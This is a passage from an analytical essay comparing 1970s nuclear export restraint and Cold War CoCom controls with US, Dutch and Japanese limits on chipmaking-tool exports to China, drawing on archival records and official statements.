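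According to Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000. So CoCom had the same collective action problem as the nuclear suppliers, and that problem can't be used to decide which reading is right.

The strictness of the controls depended on relations with Moscow. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Two years later, after Poland declared martial law, Washington tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts.

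It is hard to say whether all this held the Soviet Union back. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon calculation that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. They think central planning held the country back more than CoCom did. Managers of one Soviet chemical plant made their British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns, a level of detail that Chinese engineers do not need.

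### How close the match is

| | Nuclear suppliers, 1970s | CoCom | Chip-tool limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers affected | Countries without sensitive plants | Communist bloc | Mainly China |
| America's main rival | Soviet Union, a member | Soviet Union, the target | China, the target |
| Common list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who decides on a sale | Each exporting government | All members, unanimously | The exporting government, and sometimes Washington too |
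| What buyers could still get | Reactors and fuel, with inspections | Goods not on the lists | Less advanced tools |

The controls closely match CoCom's in purpose and in how they have grown. The Bucy Report, a Pentagon-sponsored study from 1976, argued that the West should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how to make them. It even recommended restricting computers for civilian use, because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. American officials now apply similar reasoning when they restrict chipmaking tools as well as chips.

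Presidents have also used both sets of controls as leverage. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan tightened restrictions in response to a dissident's trial and the crisis in Poland. In April 2025 Donald Trump restricted sales of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China. By August he had allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. A president seems unlikely to approve the sale of a nuclear reprocessing plant in a similar deal.

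But a government determined to keep the largest possible lead wouldn't have allowed H20 sales to China either, so if the limits are containment, Washington is applying it inconsistently. The Dutch trade minister made much the same point in November 2026, when he said it "doesn't add up" for Washington to let some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies, according to Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

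Unlike CoCom, the chip-tool limits have no committee, shared list or vote. American officials negotiate with one government at a time, and Chinese firms used the gap between the American announcement and the allied ones to stockpile machines. An ally could refuse to add an item to CoCom's list, but the foreign direct product rule lets Washington claim control over an ally's machine without the ally's agreement. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, writing for CSIS, describe the MATCH Act as "a mandate rather than a partnership".

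The allies' trade and security ties have also changed since the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members also belonged to alliances against the country they were embargoing. Today, Japan has a territorial dispute with China, but the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it. Distance mattered in CoCom as well. In 1979, some West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that Japan would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe without the committee. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* says American leverage during the Cold War rested on allies' trust in US security guarantees, and contrasts this with today's strained alliances.

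Without consent, a state can resort to a form of economic coercion that Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence." A state that controls a hub in a global network, such as chip-design software, can cut others off from it. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the chip industry is close to an ideal case, but they expect this leverage to weaken as China adapts and allies tire of its use.

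The political scientists who make the most detailed case that CoCom is the right comparison nonetheless reject the new CoCom that Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed in 2022. They think a formal body would force allies to choose publicly between Washington and their largest market. South Korea might decline to join, and the United States would then have to penalise it.

### What the buyers said

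Chinese officials were making the CoCom comparison before the October 2022 rules. *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs submission to the United Nations that April, accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing export-control groups into "a new COCOM" and named semiconductors among the technologies affected. Four years later, when the MATCH Act cleared a House committee, the Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks* objected to "overstretching the concept of national security".

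The 2022 submission also argues that the peaceful use of science and technology is an inalienable right of all countries, which fits the containment reading less well. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses this language for nuclear energy, and the submission extends it to fields from biotechnology to chips. The ministry presents China as the largest developing country and links its complaint to older protests by the Non-Aligned Movement. The UN General Assembly first passed a similar Chinese resolution in 2021, by a close vote. Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the United States was among 55 countries that voted against it.

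China gains from having a dispute between great powers treated as one between rich and poor countries, but the grievance is decades older than the chip-tool limits. When West Germany and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement in 1975, the American embassy reported in *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that Brazilians across the political spectrum believed the United States resented losing a lucrative contract and wanted to keep their country dependent. They mostly dismissed talk of non-proliferation as a pretext. Brazil's government had already refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that it compromised the technological future of countries without the bomb.

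Silveira made the case more carefully in 1977. He wrote that if Brazil accepted the American fuel offer, it would make huge investments and end up in "a permanent situation of dependence". He said Brazil could not accept a lower status than Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden or Japan, which had their own civilian nuclear capabilities. He also opposed an internationally owned plant, even one in Brazil, because it would raise security and sovereignty problems. A Chinese official could make most of the same arguments about the chip-tool limits.

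So the nuclear rules were less even-handed than they would have to be for the containment reading to hold. They named no country, but the burden fell on countries that did not yet have sensitive plants. Good relations with Washington also helped. Patti and Spektor show that Kissinger resisted pressure from Congress and his own administration for a dedicated non-proliferation policy towards Brazil, and tried to accommodate its ambitions because he valued the alliance. The cases of Brazil and China therefore differ mostly in degree on discrimination and dependence.

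The two cases differ more in what Washington wanted. The State Department telegram says that Brazil appeared to want the ability to build a nuclear explosive, so the American worry was more than a pretext. The telegram also says that Brazil's rise was expected to give the country interests more like America's. The embassy did not want Brazil to be poor or backward. American chip policy, by contrast, does seem concerned with how advanced China's industry becomes, because Sullivan said that the size of the lead was the point.

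### Chips in weapons laboratories

American officials answer that China uses the chips in weapons work. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. According to Allen, the university kept building them with the banned chips, which it bought through shell companies. China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory also obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips, including types sold openly on the shopping site Taobao. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that the Chinese military has used American chips in modelling related to nuclear weapons. Allen argues that if Beijing deliberately merges its civilian and military technology, Washington can't keep chips from the military without also keeping them from civilian users.

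This narrows the gap between the two products, but by less than it first appears. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so better computers may improve its arsenal but can't add to the number of nuclear states. A weapons laboratory also needs only a few thousand chips, and small batches are easy to smuggle. Limits on chipmaking tools mostly affect whether China can make chips by the million, so the military case for them depends mainly on uses that need huge amounts of computing, such as training large AI models. Even a strong military case would not make the limits a form of non-proliferation, since CoCom's members also embargoed computers because of what the Soviet armed forces might do with them.

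## The view that the allies decided for themselves

Each allied government said it had weighed the risks and decided for itself what its firms should stop selling. In the two readings so far, by contrast, the United States organises the restrictions and its allies go along. If the governments' account is true, they were acting on concerns they already had, and American pressure mattered less than either reading implies.

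### Four decisions

France acted first. In December 1976, a new government council on nuclear exports halted further sales of reprocessing plants but left the contract with Pakistan in place, according to Hilfrich's *Roots of animosity* (2014), a history based mainly on German archives. French officials said they wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Three months later, Jean-Marie Soutou, a senior diplomat, told the West Germans that this was a military question, in which commercial considerations always had to come second.

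West Germany's announcement of June 1977 covered reprocessing technology as well as whole plants. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt assured Jimmy Carter that it would not affect existing contracts. His government said it was committed to non-proliferation, as it had ten weeks earlier, when it still preferred inspecting sensitive plants to withholding them. Neither the French nor the German announcement named a buyer, set an end date or dealt with enrichment, which was also part of the Brazilian deal.

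The Dutch decision came in two stages. In the first, on 8 March 2023, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament that the government would restrict the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. In her letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she gave three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. She would have preferred to add the tools to the Wassenaar Arrangement's international list, but Russia could block that, so the government would also write a national list.

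The official gazette, the Staatscourant, published the list on 30 June in the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). A machine that uses light of 193 nanometres needs a licence if its resolution is 45 nanometres or finer and it can align one pattern on another to within 1.5 nanometres. The ministry calculates resolution with the half-pitch formula and sets k, the factory-skill factor, at 0.25. Immersion machines then meet the resolution condition, while dry DUV machines, at about 52 nanometres, do not. Older immersion models are exempt because they don't meet the alignment condition. The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit but sets k at 0.35, which puts an immersion machine at 50 nanometres and leaves it uncontrolled, so the Dutch brought these machines under control largely by lowering k.

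The Dutch rule also covers three kinds of deposition tool and the thin covers, called pellicles, that protect the masks in EUV machines. It applies to all exports outside the European Union and makes no exception for contracts already signed. Officials expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

In *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023), Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament, asked Schreinemacher why the March letter had not mentioned China. She replied that Dutch export policy was "country-neutral", though officials would consider the destination in each case. She planned no end date, but said the government could withdraw the rule if the need for it passed. Eppink also asked whether she favoured something like OPEC for countries that make chip machines. She did not take up the idea, and pointed instead to the Wassenaar Arrangement and to talks with other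 producing countries.

On 31 March 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that it was adding 23 types of tool to its control list: eleven for deposition, four related to lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. At the announcement, the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said he had no particular country in mind and denied that Japan was following the American rules of October 2022 (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

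Japanese firms would need an individual licence for each sale to about 160 countries, including China. A simpler general licence could cover exports to 42 other countries and regions. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary from a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, shows that for the general licence METI chose the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. With this list of trusted buyers, METI in effect avoided having to list the countries it distrusted.

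METI gave its formal explanation in *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). It said it wanted to prevent military use of the tools and to supplement the Wassenaar list, and that it had taken account of recent export controls in "relevant countries", presumably the United States above all.

| | France, 1976 | West Germany, 1977 | Netherlands, 2023 | Japan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
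| What it covered | Reprocessing plants | Reprocessing plants and technology | Newer immersion DUV machines, some deposition tools, EUV pellicles | 23 types of chipmaking tool |
| Form | Refusal | Refusal | Licence requirement | Licence requirement |
| Country named | None | None | None | None |
| Main reason given | Non-proliferation | Non-proliferation | Public security | Preventing military use |
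| Signed contracts | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| End date | None | None | None | None |

France and West Germany refused a whole class of sale but exempted the contracts that had caused the dispute with Washington. The Netherlands and Japan exempted no contracts, but they only required firms to apply for permission to export, and Nishimura stressed that this was a control and not a ban. How much the two governments withhold depends on how officials later decide each application.

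### Who wanted restraint anyway

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was the main advocate of restraint in Paris. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that he assured Gerald Ford in December 1974 that he shared the American concern about proliferation. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, wanted to go on exporting, as did the French Atomic Energy Commission, which had run nuclear export policy almost alone. Chirac's Gaullists saw some benefit in a world with more nuclear powers, because the two superpowers would dominate it less.

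After Chirac resigned in August 1976, Giscard could create the council that made the December announcement. The commission now needed the council's approval for any technology it promised to a foreign buyer and for the loans that went with it. But diplomats still depended on the commission's experts to tell them which exports were dangerous, and one of these experts assured the foreign ministry that anybody could do reprocessing.

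In Bonn, the advocates of stricter safeguards were officials, and at first they lost. Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament specialist, warned in February 1975 that the safeguards planned for the Brazil deal were inadequate. A few weeks later Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, raised similar concerns with the German embassy. The cabinet paper nevertheless followed the advice of Peter Hermes, who headed the Foreign Office's trade section and supported the deal.

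Roth tried again shortly before the signing in June. He called the claim that the agreement served non-proliferation a "self-delusion" and insisted that the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, see his memorandum. Genscher wrote on it that officials should hold consultations, but they never did. In November they filed the memorandum as "no longer urgent".

In July 1975, after West Germany had signed its agreement with Brazil, Günter van Well, the head of the Foreign Office's political section, proposed pausing further deals until the suppliers had agreed on guidelines. He also advised against a planned sale to Iran. Four months later, Schmidt told the Shah that West Germany would follow only its own interests.

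Yet the policy of June 1977 looks much like van Well's proposal. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil, stopped offering reprocessing plants to anyone else and quietly dropped the Iranian plan. The idea had been available inside the government for two years, but Schmidt adopted it only after Henry Kissinger had asked for a similar pause and Carter had turned the issue into a public quarrel.

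No memorandum like Roth's has come out of The Hague or Tokyo, but officials in both capitals were working on the subject before the American rules of October 2022. The Dutch cabinet adopted its aims for chip exports on 18 December 2020. Schreinemacher disclosed this in an earlier letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), and added that officials used reports from the civilian and military intelligence services when assessing exports.

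This is good evidence that the Dutch cabinet was worried about chip technology before Washington went public, though weaker evidence that the cabinet would have restricted immersion machines without being asked. The 2020 framework set out how officials should judge a licence application, but firms did not need a Dutch licence to export an immersion machine until September 2023.

In June 2021, an advisory committee to Japan's METI recommended that countries with a technology and common aims should coordinate their export controls in a small group, and it urged caution about measures that Japan took alone. CISTEC describes the committee's report in its comments on the draft rules, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). So there was Japanese support for tighter controls before the American rules, but it was for joint controls, which does not fit well with Nishimura's account of a separate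 national decision.

### What the allies said in private

On 1 October 1976, eleven weeks before the French announcement, French foreign minister Louis de Guiringaud met Ford and Kissinger. "We would like it to appear that our policy in this area is independent," he told them, according to the American memorandum that Sarkar quotes. He acknowledged that France was coordinating the policy with them and asked for advance notice of any American statement, so that the French government could publish something first.

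After that, it is hard to take a French claim of independence at face value. But de Guiringaud did not say that France was acting against its will. Giscard had favoured restraint for almost two years, and a government can coordinate a policy that it wants for its own reasons. He needed to avoid giving the Gaullists a chance to accuse him of obeying Washington.

The same worry explains why Giscard's government preferred buyers to cancel their own contracts. If South Korea or Pakistan withdrew, France would not owe its nuclear industry compensation, and nobody could say that France had given in. France told the Americans in September 1975 that it would not cancel the Pakistani plant but would not oppose their efforts to talk Pakistan out of it.

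West German officials also wanted to avoid appearing to yield to American pressure. In December 1976 Hans Lautenschlager, a senior Foreign Office official, told the American ambassador that the agreement with Brazil could not change, but that something had to be done about president-elect Carter's concerns. Genscher told the Americans the following March that the less his government seemed to be acting under pressure, the more flexible it could be. Bonn then timed its April declaration on non-proliferation to come out just before Carter's.

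Historians disagree about whose pressure led Bonn to announce its policy in June. Hilfrich notes that some give more weight to French pressure than to American. By then French diplomats were trying to distance their own policy from the Brazilian deal, and they wanted Bonn to stop defending the deal as a matter of principle. Krause (2005), in *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes Germany's later restraint to American pressure, especially the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Congress didn't pass that law until 1978, so it can help explain why Bonn kept to the policy, but it can't explain the announcement unless the bill already before Congress had an effect. On either account, foreign pressure influenced Bonn's decision.

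No remark as blunt as de Guiringaud's has surfaced about 2023, but later events cast doubt on the public denials. In December 2022 two Dutch members of parliament asked about a newspaper report that the cabinet had agreed to limit chip exports to China. Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues' *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022) records the ministers' reply that no policy change was under way and that the Netherlands made its own assessments. Schreinemacher announced such a change eleven weeks later.

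Nishimura gave a similar answer on 14 February 2023, saying that Japan had made no decision to tighten its controls, in another METI transcript also titled *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). But sources told Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS that the understanding reached in late January already included limits on advanced lithography machines and a promise not to backfill American sales. Both governments' denials may have been literally true, because neither had finished writing its rules, but the denials still gave their parliaments and press a misleading picture of how far the talks had gone.

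Allen and Benson thought the allies wanted secrecy because they feared Chinese retaliation. Giscard had a different motive, since his critics were at home. Both the Netherlands and Japan sold a great deal to China and had reason to present their rules as general ones. Schreinemacher told parliament in April 2023 that Dutch officials were explaining the "country-neutral" measures to Beijing, and she mentioned that Dutch trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 (*China*, 2023).

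She was more open about the American role than Nishimura was. In her March letter, she said talks with international partners had also shown the need for new controls. The explanatory note to the Dutch rule mentions the long-term security of the country's allies as well as its own.

CISTEC supported the Japanese controls but was "somewhat perplexed" by how METI explained them. Its staff had understood the measure as part of a joint effort and thought the ministry had made it sound purely Japanese. They thought this was because the United States had moved first, which left Japanese officials anxious to deny that they were following. CISTEC asked METI to say plainly that it was acting with others. CISTEC was guessing at the ministry's motives, but it knew the system well and had no obvious reason to embarrass the government.

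The Japanese news agency Jiji Press was blunter, reporting in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that Japan had aligned itself with the United States and had exports to China in mind.

The contents of Japan's list partly support Nishimura. CISTEC compared the Japanese deposition controls with the American list of October 2022 and found that one of the eleven Japanese entries covered at least 95% of the American list, while the other ten covered tools that were not on it. A ministry that was simply copying Washington would not have added those ten entries. However, Allen and Benson expected the United States to ask each ally for controls suited to its own industry, so a longer Japanese list could also be what Washington wanted.

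METI later spoke more openly about coordinating with other countries. When it added more emerging technologies to its controls in 2025, it said in *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) that it was acting "under international coordination".

### How far to trust the stated reasons

Officials had to give reasons that the law allowed. Under the EU regulation that the Dutch used, a member state can add goods to its own control list only to protect public security or human rights. Japan's foreign trade law requires licences for exports that could threaten international peace and security, and METI's explanation repeats that phrase. A minister who mainly wanted to please Washington would have had to give the same reasons as one who feared Chinese weapons, so we can infer little about ministers' motives from the reasons they gave.

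The reasons France gave were incomplete in a different way. Soutou said that commerce had to come second, but he also explained that France would offer foreign customers a guaranteed fuel service in place of reprocessing plants. French officials had worked out that reprocessing other countries' fuel at home would earn more than helping them do it themselves. Acting on the concern about proliferation therefore cost France less, though this does not make the concern false.

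The stated reasons are probably sincere, but they don't explain why the governments acted when they did. France has the best claim to have decided for itself, because its president wanted restraint early and reorganized parts of the government to get it. West Germany has the weakest claim, because its own officials advised restraint and its leaders ignored them until foreign pressure grew. The Netherlands and Japan are harder to judge. Both were considering tighter controls before October 2022, but no public evidence shows that either planned to restrict these particular tools.

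Historians can judge how much pressure Bonn was under because they have dated memoranda and more than one record of the same meeting. In May 1976, Kissinger told Genscher that he himself was having doubts about selling reprocessing plants. The German note-taker emphasised Kissinger's warning about trouble with Congress, which made the objection easier to dismiss. Anyone who read only the German record would underestimate the pressure.

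For the chip-tool limits, the equivalent papers are still secret. They include the confidential annex to Schreinemacher's December 2022 letter, which only members of parliament could read, and the three governments' notes from the talks that led to the January understanding. A Dutch or Japanese proposal to control immersion machines, written before the first American request, would be strong evidence that the allies decided for themselves. A draft list sent from Washington would suggest the opposite. Licensing records would also help, because Allen and Benson warn that the Dutch government could switch from judging applications case by case to presuming refusal without publishing the change.

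## How pressure was applied in Bonn, Paris, The Hague and Tokyo

American officials first asked West Germany to delay its nuclear agreement with Brazil. In early March 1975 Fred Iklé, the arms control chief, asked it to wait until the nuclear suppliers had settled common rules. A few weeks later Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, asked Bonn to wait until it had added more safeguards.

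Peter Hermes, the German official in charge of the deal, feared that waiting would lose the contract, possibly to an American company, according to Hilfrich. Bonn didn't wait, but it negotiated an inspection agreement with Brazil and the IAEA. The agreement went beyond the IAEA's usual terms because it also applied to know-how from the deal that Brazil used elsewhere (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*).

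Nobody at the top of the American government pushed for more. Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in May, July and October 1975, and Cleary found that Brazil did not come up at any of the meetings. In June Kissinger assured the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that the safeguards satisfied Washington. So it is not very surprising that Schmidt publicly said in October that the American government had never protested, though his ambassador in Washington later had to tell him this was wrong.

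According to Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, Kissinger limited the pressure because he feared that France would take the order if West Germany dropped it, and that a quarrel might push Brazil away from the West. He also decided against using American troops in Europe as leverage. Some in Congress openly linked the troops to the sale. Senator John Pastore complained that the Senate had put off troop withdrawals that year to please the Germans, who had then not even consulted Washington about Brazil.

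By May 1976 Kissinger had gone further and asked Genscher for a moratorium on selling reprocessing plants. He argued that a German share in running a plant was no protection if the buyer could throw the Germans out. Genscher called the idea "very difficult", and his officials replied that a moratorium should not affect the deals with Brazil or Iran, which were the ones Kissinger was worried about. In July Kissinger objected to the Iranian deal before anyone had signed it. Sarkar explains that the Germans had complained that the Americans objected too late to the Brazilian deal, and Kissinger wanted to avoid the same complaint about Iran.

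Kissinger would not go beyond asking. During a review of nuclear policy that summer, he warned that if the suppliers refused to follow voluntarily, the United States would have to "coerce them or jeopardize our non-proliferation policy". He called this choice a trap and advised against any strategy that led to it. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt had said in March that coercing allies by cutting off their nuclear fuel "would mean the death knell for NATO". Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed threatening such a cutoff the same year. Kissinger and Sonnenfeldt believed it would hurt the allies, but they thought the damage to the alliance would be worse than the nuclear sales.

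Kissinger sometimes applied pressure by warning of what someone else might do. He told the Germans that their deals with Brazil and Iran were "quite reasonable" but that they could expect sanctions if Jimmy Carter won the election.

### Carter's demands

Carter's party platform promised nuclear fuel only to countries that cooperated on non-proliferation. In late November 1976, Vice President-elect Walter Mondale privately asked Schmidt not to carry out the agreement with Brazil before the inauguration. Schmidt agreed to wait, which in practice meant holding back the blueprints for the plants.

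Mondale flew to Bonn in late January 1977 and asked for a temporary suspension while the new administration reviewed the agreement, according to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*. Schmidt had asked for confidentiality, but American newspapers soon reported that he had agreed to look for ways to change the deal, though his government thought there was nothing to negotiate.

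When Hermes went to Washington in February, the Americans offered to guarantee enriched uranium for Brazil's reactors, so that Brazil would not need its own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Genscher had wanted to explore this, but Hermes had ruled it out before he left. He told the Americans that their recent deliveries to Brazil and Europe had been late, and that American fuel would compete with uranium that Urenco, a European consortium, was due to supply. He also turned down three-way talks with Brazil. Warren Christopher of the State Department then warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without further consultation.

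The complaint about late deliveries had a real basis. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission had stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts. Sarkar describes this as a commercial decision made with little thought for how allies would react, but it gave West Germany and France a strong reason to develop their own fuel industries. It also made US offers of guaranteed fuel less valuable.

In late March Carter asked Germany to comment within 72 hours on a nuclear policy statement he was about to make. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum and ordered officials to send the blueprints before Carter spoke.

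Bonn had ignored an explicit warning, and the main immediate result was a friendlier tone from Washington. In his statement of 7 April, Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as West Germany. An American official told the European Commission that an embargo on uranium deliveries would end within six weeks, and Carter wrote to Schmidt suggesting that they stop arguing about Brazil until they could meet.

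The United States also scaled back its offer of fuel. At a summit in London in May, Carter dismissed as impractical the idea that the United States would store other countries' spent fuel. A country that gave up reprocessing would then get fresh fuel but no help with the waste. Schmidt remarked to Japan's prime minister that the Americans did not want to offer a full fuel service after all.

West Germany stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers in June, but by then the French were pressing it too. At the same summit President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told Schmidt that France did not want to become his accomplice if German firms passed on French reprocessing technology. Schmidt could dismiss American objections as commercial rivalry or moralising, but that was harder to do when they came from a neighbour with its own export industry.

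### An American veto in West Berlin

In one case the United States had direct legal power over a German export. India wanted compressors for a heavy-water plant, but Canada and the United States had refused to license that type of compressor after India's nuclear test. Borsig, a West Berlin firm, agreed to supply them, and the West German government approved the sale in July 1975. But Britain, France and the United States still had occupation rights in West Berlin, so Borsig also needed permission from their joint authority, the Allied Kommandatura.

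Washington asked the Kommandatura to postpone its decision rather than refuse openly, because the press might accuse the occupying powers of strangling West Berlin's economy. It brought Canada into the protest so that the objection would look less like an exercise of occupation powers and more like a non-proliferation effort. By May 1976 Bonn had told Borsig that it would not get a licence. German officials also considered having Borsig make the compressors in West Germany, where the Allies had no veto.

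In 1977 West Germany added such compressors to its export-control list, and in 1978 it told the Americans that the sale would not go ahead. India replied that this was no great problem, since it had dropped the purchase two years earlier and was making its own compressors. The pressure led West Germany to tighten its export controls but had little effect on India's programme.

The United States had legal leverage over a foreign firm and preferred to use it quietly, to get the firm's own government to act. This is the closest nuclear parallel to the extraterritorial controls on chipmaking tools. The firm could also have escaped that leverage by moving production, much as a toolmaker today might try to escape the controls by replacing its American parts.

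### The Dutch and British refusals

Brazil's first choice for enriching uranium was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. West Germany developed its centrifuges with Britain and the Netherlands in Urenco, so it needed their consent to export them, and both refused.

It is unclear how far those who vetoed the centrifuge sale were acting for Washington. Bandarra cites a Brazilian admiral's testimony that the United States inspired the veto, and the Wilson Center reports that the Ford administration pressed Bonn to take centrifuges out of the deal. But Britain also lodged a diplomatic protest in April 1975, and Hermes himself thought selling centrifuges was dangerous because they could make weapons-grade uranium. The sale had enough opponents that the veto may not have needed American prompting.

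The refusal left Brazil with the jet nozzle, an experimental German process that blows uranium gas along a tight curve so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Hermes argued that it used so much electricity that Brazil would find it hard to misuse. According to Bandarra, South Africa later undermined that argument by making nuclear explosives with nozzle technology. In Brazil, though, the process proved impractical. Keeping out the centrifuge probably limited what Brazil got from the agreement more than anything else foreign governments did. It worked because Britain and the Netherlands had the power to refuse.

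The Dutch went further. In October 1976 a committee of the three Urenco governments agreed to supply the enriched uranium Brazil needed for its reactors until its own plant was working, but in December the Dutch government demanded stricter conditions. It wanted Brazil to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argued that even with inspectors present, Brazil could use reprocessing to make a "crude explosive device".

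In the 1970s, the Dutch also had reason to be cautious without an explicit American threat. Urenco was planning an enrichment plant at Almelo, in the eastern Netherlands, that depended on supplies from the United States. According to Bandarra, the Dutch feared that Washington would retaliate against Almelo if Urenco helped Brazil, and they proposed delaying the exports to Brazil until the plant was built.

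Schmidt answered the Dutch with the backfilling argument, warning that Brazil might turn to France or the United States if they did not agree by the end of March 1978. The three governments settled that year. Brazil would store its plutonium under West German supervision, the Dutch and British could visit the store on request, and Bonn would notify The Hague whenever related material moved. Brazil also promised not to export reprocessed material without West German consent.

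The Dutch had won real conditions, but they had also convinced Schmidt that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant. If it had built one soon enough, the Dutch would have had much less say over the next deal.

### What Washington traded in Paris

Sarkar argues that the United States did better in Paris than in Bonn because it had things to trade. In 1975 the French had four requests before the American government:

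- France wanted a CYBER 76, one of the most powerful computers in the world, for its nuclear weapons programme. A 1964 presidential directive barred such help, because France kept its nuclear force independent of NATO.
- It wanted permission from CoCom to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.
- Framatome, the French reactor builder, used designs licensed from Westinghouse and wanted fewer American approvals for its exports.
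- France wanted to leave in the Soviet Union the depleted uranium that remains after enrichment. The American position in CoCom was that it should come back.

The State Department advised acting on the French requests and asking in return for safeguards on reactors and restraint in sales of sensitive technology. It also wanted future contracts to ban "peaceful" nuclear explosions and France to keep consulting the United States about difficult cases.

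In May 1976, shortly before Giscard's state visit, Kissinger advised Ford to approve the computer as a single exception and leave the 1964 directive in force. France would have to ask again next time, so the United States would keep some leverage. He told Ford that the favour could make it easier to get French help tightening the suppliers' guidelines on reprocessing plants.

His advice shows that he meant it as a trade, but Giscard already favoured restraint, so the trade may not have changed his mind. American favours probably helped Giscard more at home, where he could use them to show the Gaullists that cooperation with Washington brought benefits.

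Sarkar gives three reasons why Bonn got fewer rewards. West Germany was already inside the main non-proliferation arrangements, so Washington did not need to offer rewards to bring it in. It also depended on American protection, while France had its own bomb and had left NATO's integrated command. Finally, many independent firms handled West Germany's nuclear exports, so a deal with the government did not determine what the industry would do, whereas the French state largely controlled its nuclear companies.

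This fits the evidence well, except that Washington did have at least one reward to offer West Germany. In June 1975, two weeks before Bonn signed its agreement with Brazil, Ford agreed to exempt a West German reactor sale to the Soviet Union from CoCom's restrictions, subject to conditions. The later concession to France followed the same lines. There is no sign that Washington asked Bonn for restraint in return for the exemption.

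### Pressing the buyers instead

French officials preferred the buyers to cancel, so the United States pressed the buyers, South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea was planning to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. According to Cleary, American officials threatened to end help for its civilian nuclear programme and to withdraw the American troops defending it from North Korea. The troop threat was believable because the United States had announced in 1970 that it would cut its forces there from 63,000 to 42,000.

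American officials also argued that a bomb would harm South Korea's own security. In August 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told President Park Chung-hee that it would give the Soviet Union a justification for threatening South Korea with nuclear weapons. South Korea gave up the plant in December 1975, according to Cleary, or in January 1976, according to Sarkar.

The same method failed in Pakistan. The French engineering firm SGN had signed a contract in December 1974 for a reprocessing plant there. Ford wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in March 1976 asking him to give up the plant, and in August the Americans offered 100 A-7 attack aircraft if he agreed. They also warned him that Carter might "make an example" of Pakistan, but Bhutto kept the contract.

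Kissinger saw that he had little leverage over Pakistan because the United States had sold it few weapons since lifting an arms embargo in February 1975, so a threat to withhold them changed almost nothing. Indian diplomats thought his highly visible trip to Pakistan and France in August 1976 had made it harder for Bhutto to back down without humiliation.

In June 1976, Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which cut off American aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing plants without full-scope safeguards. German officials wondered whether it might apply to their country, but losing aid threatened Pakistan far more than West Germany. The Carter administration had stopped development aid to Pakistan by September 1977, but Pakistan did not change its mind.

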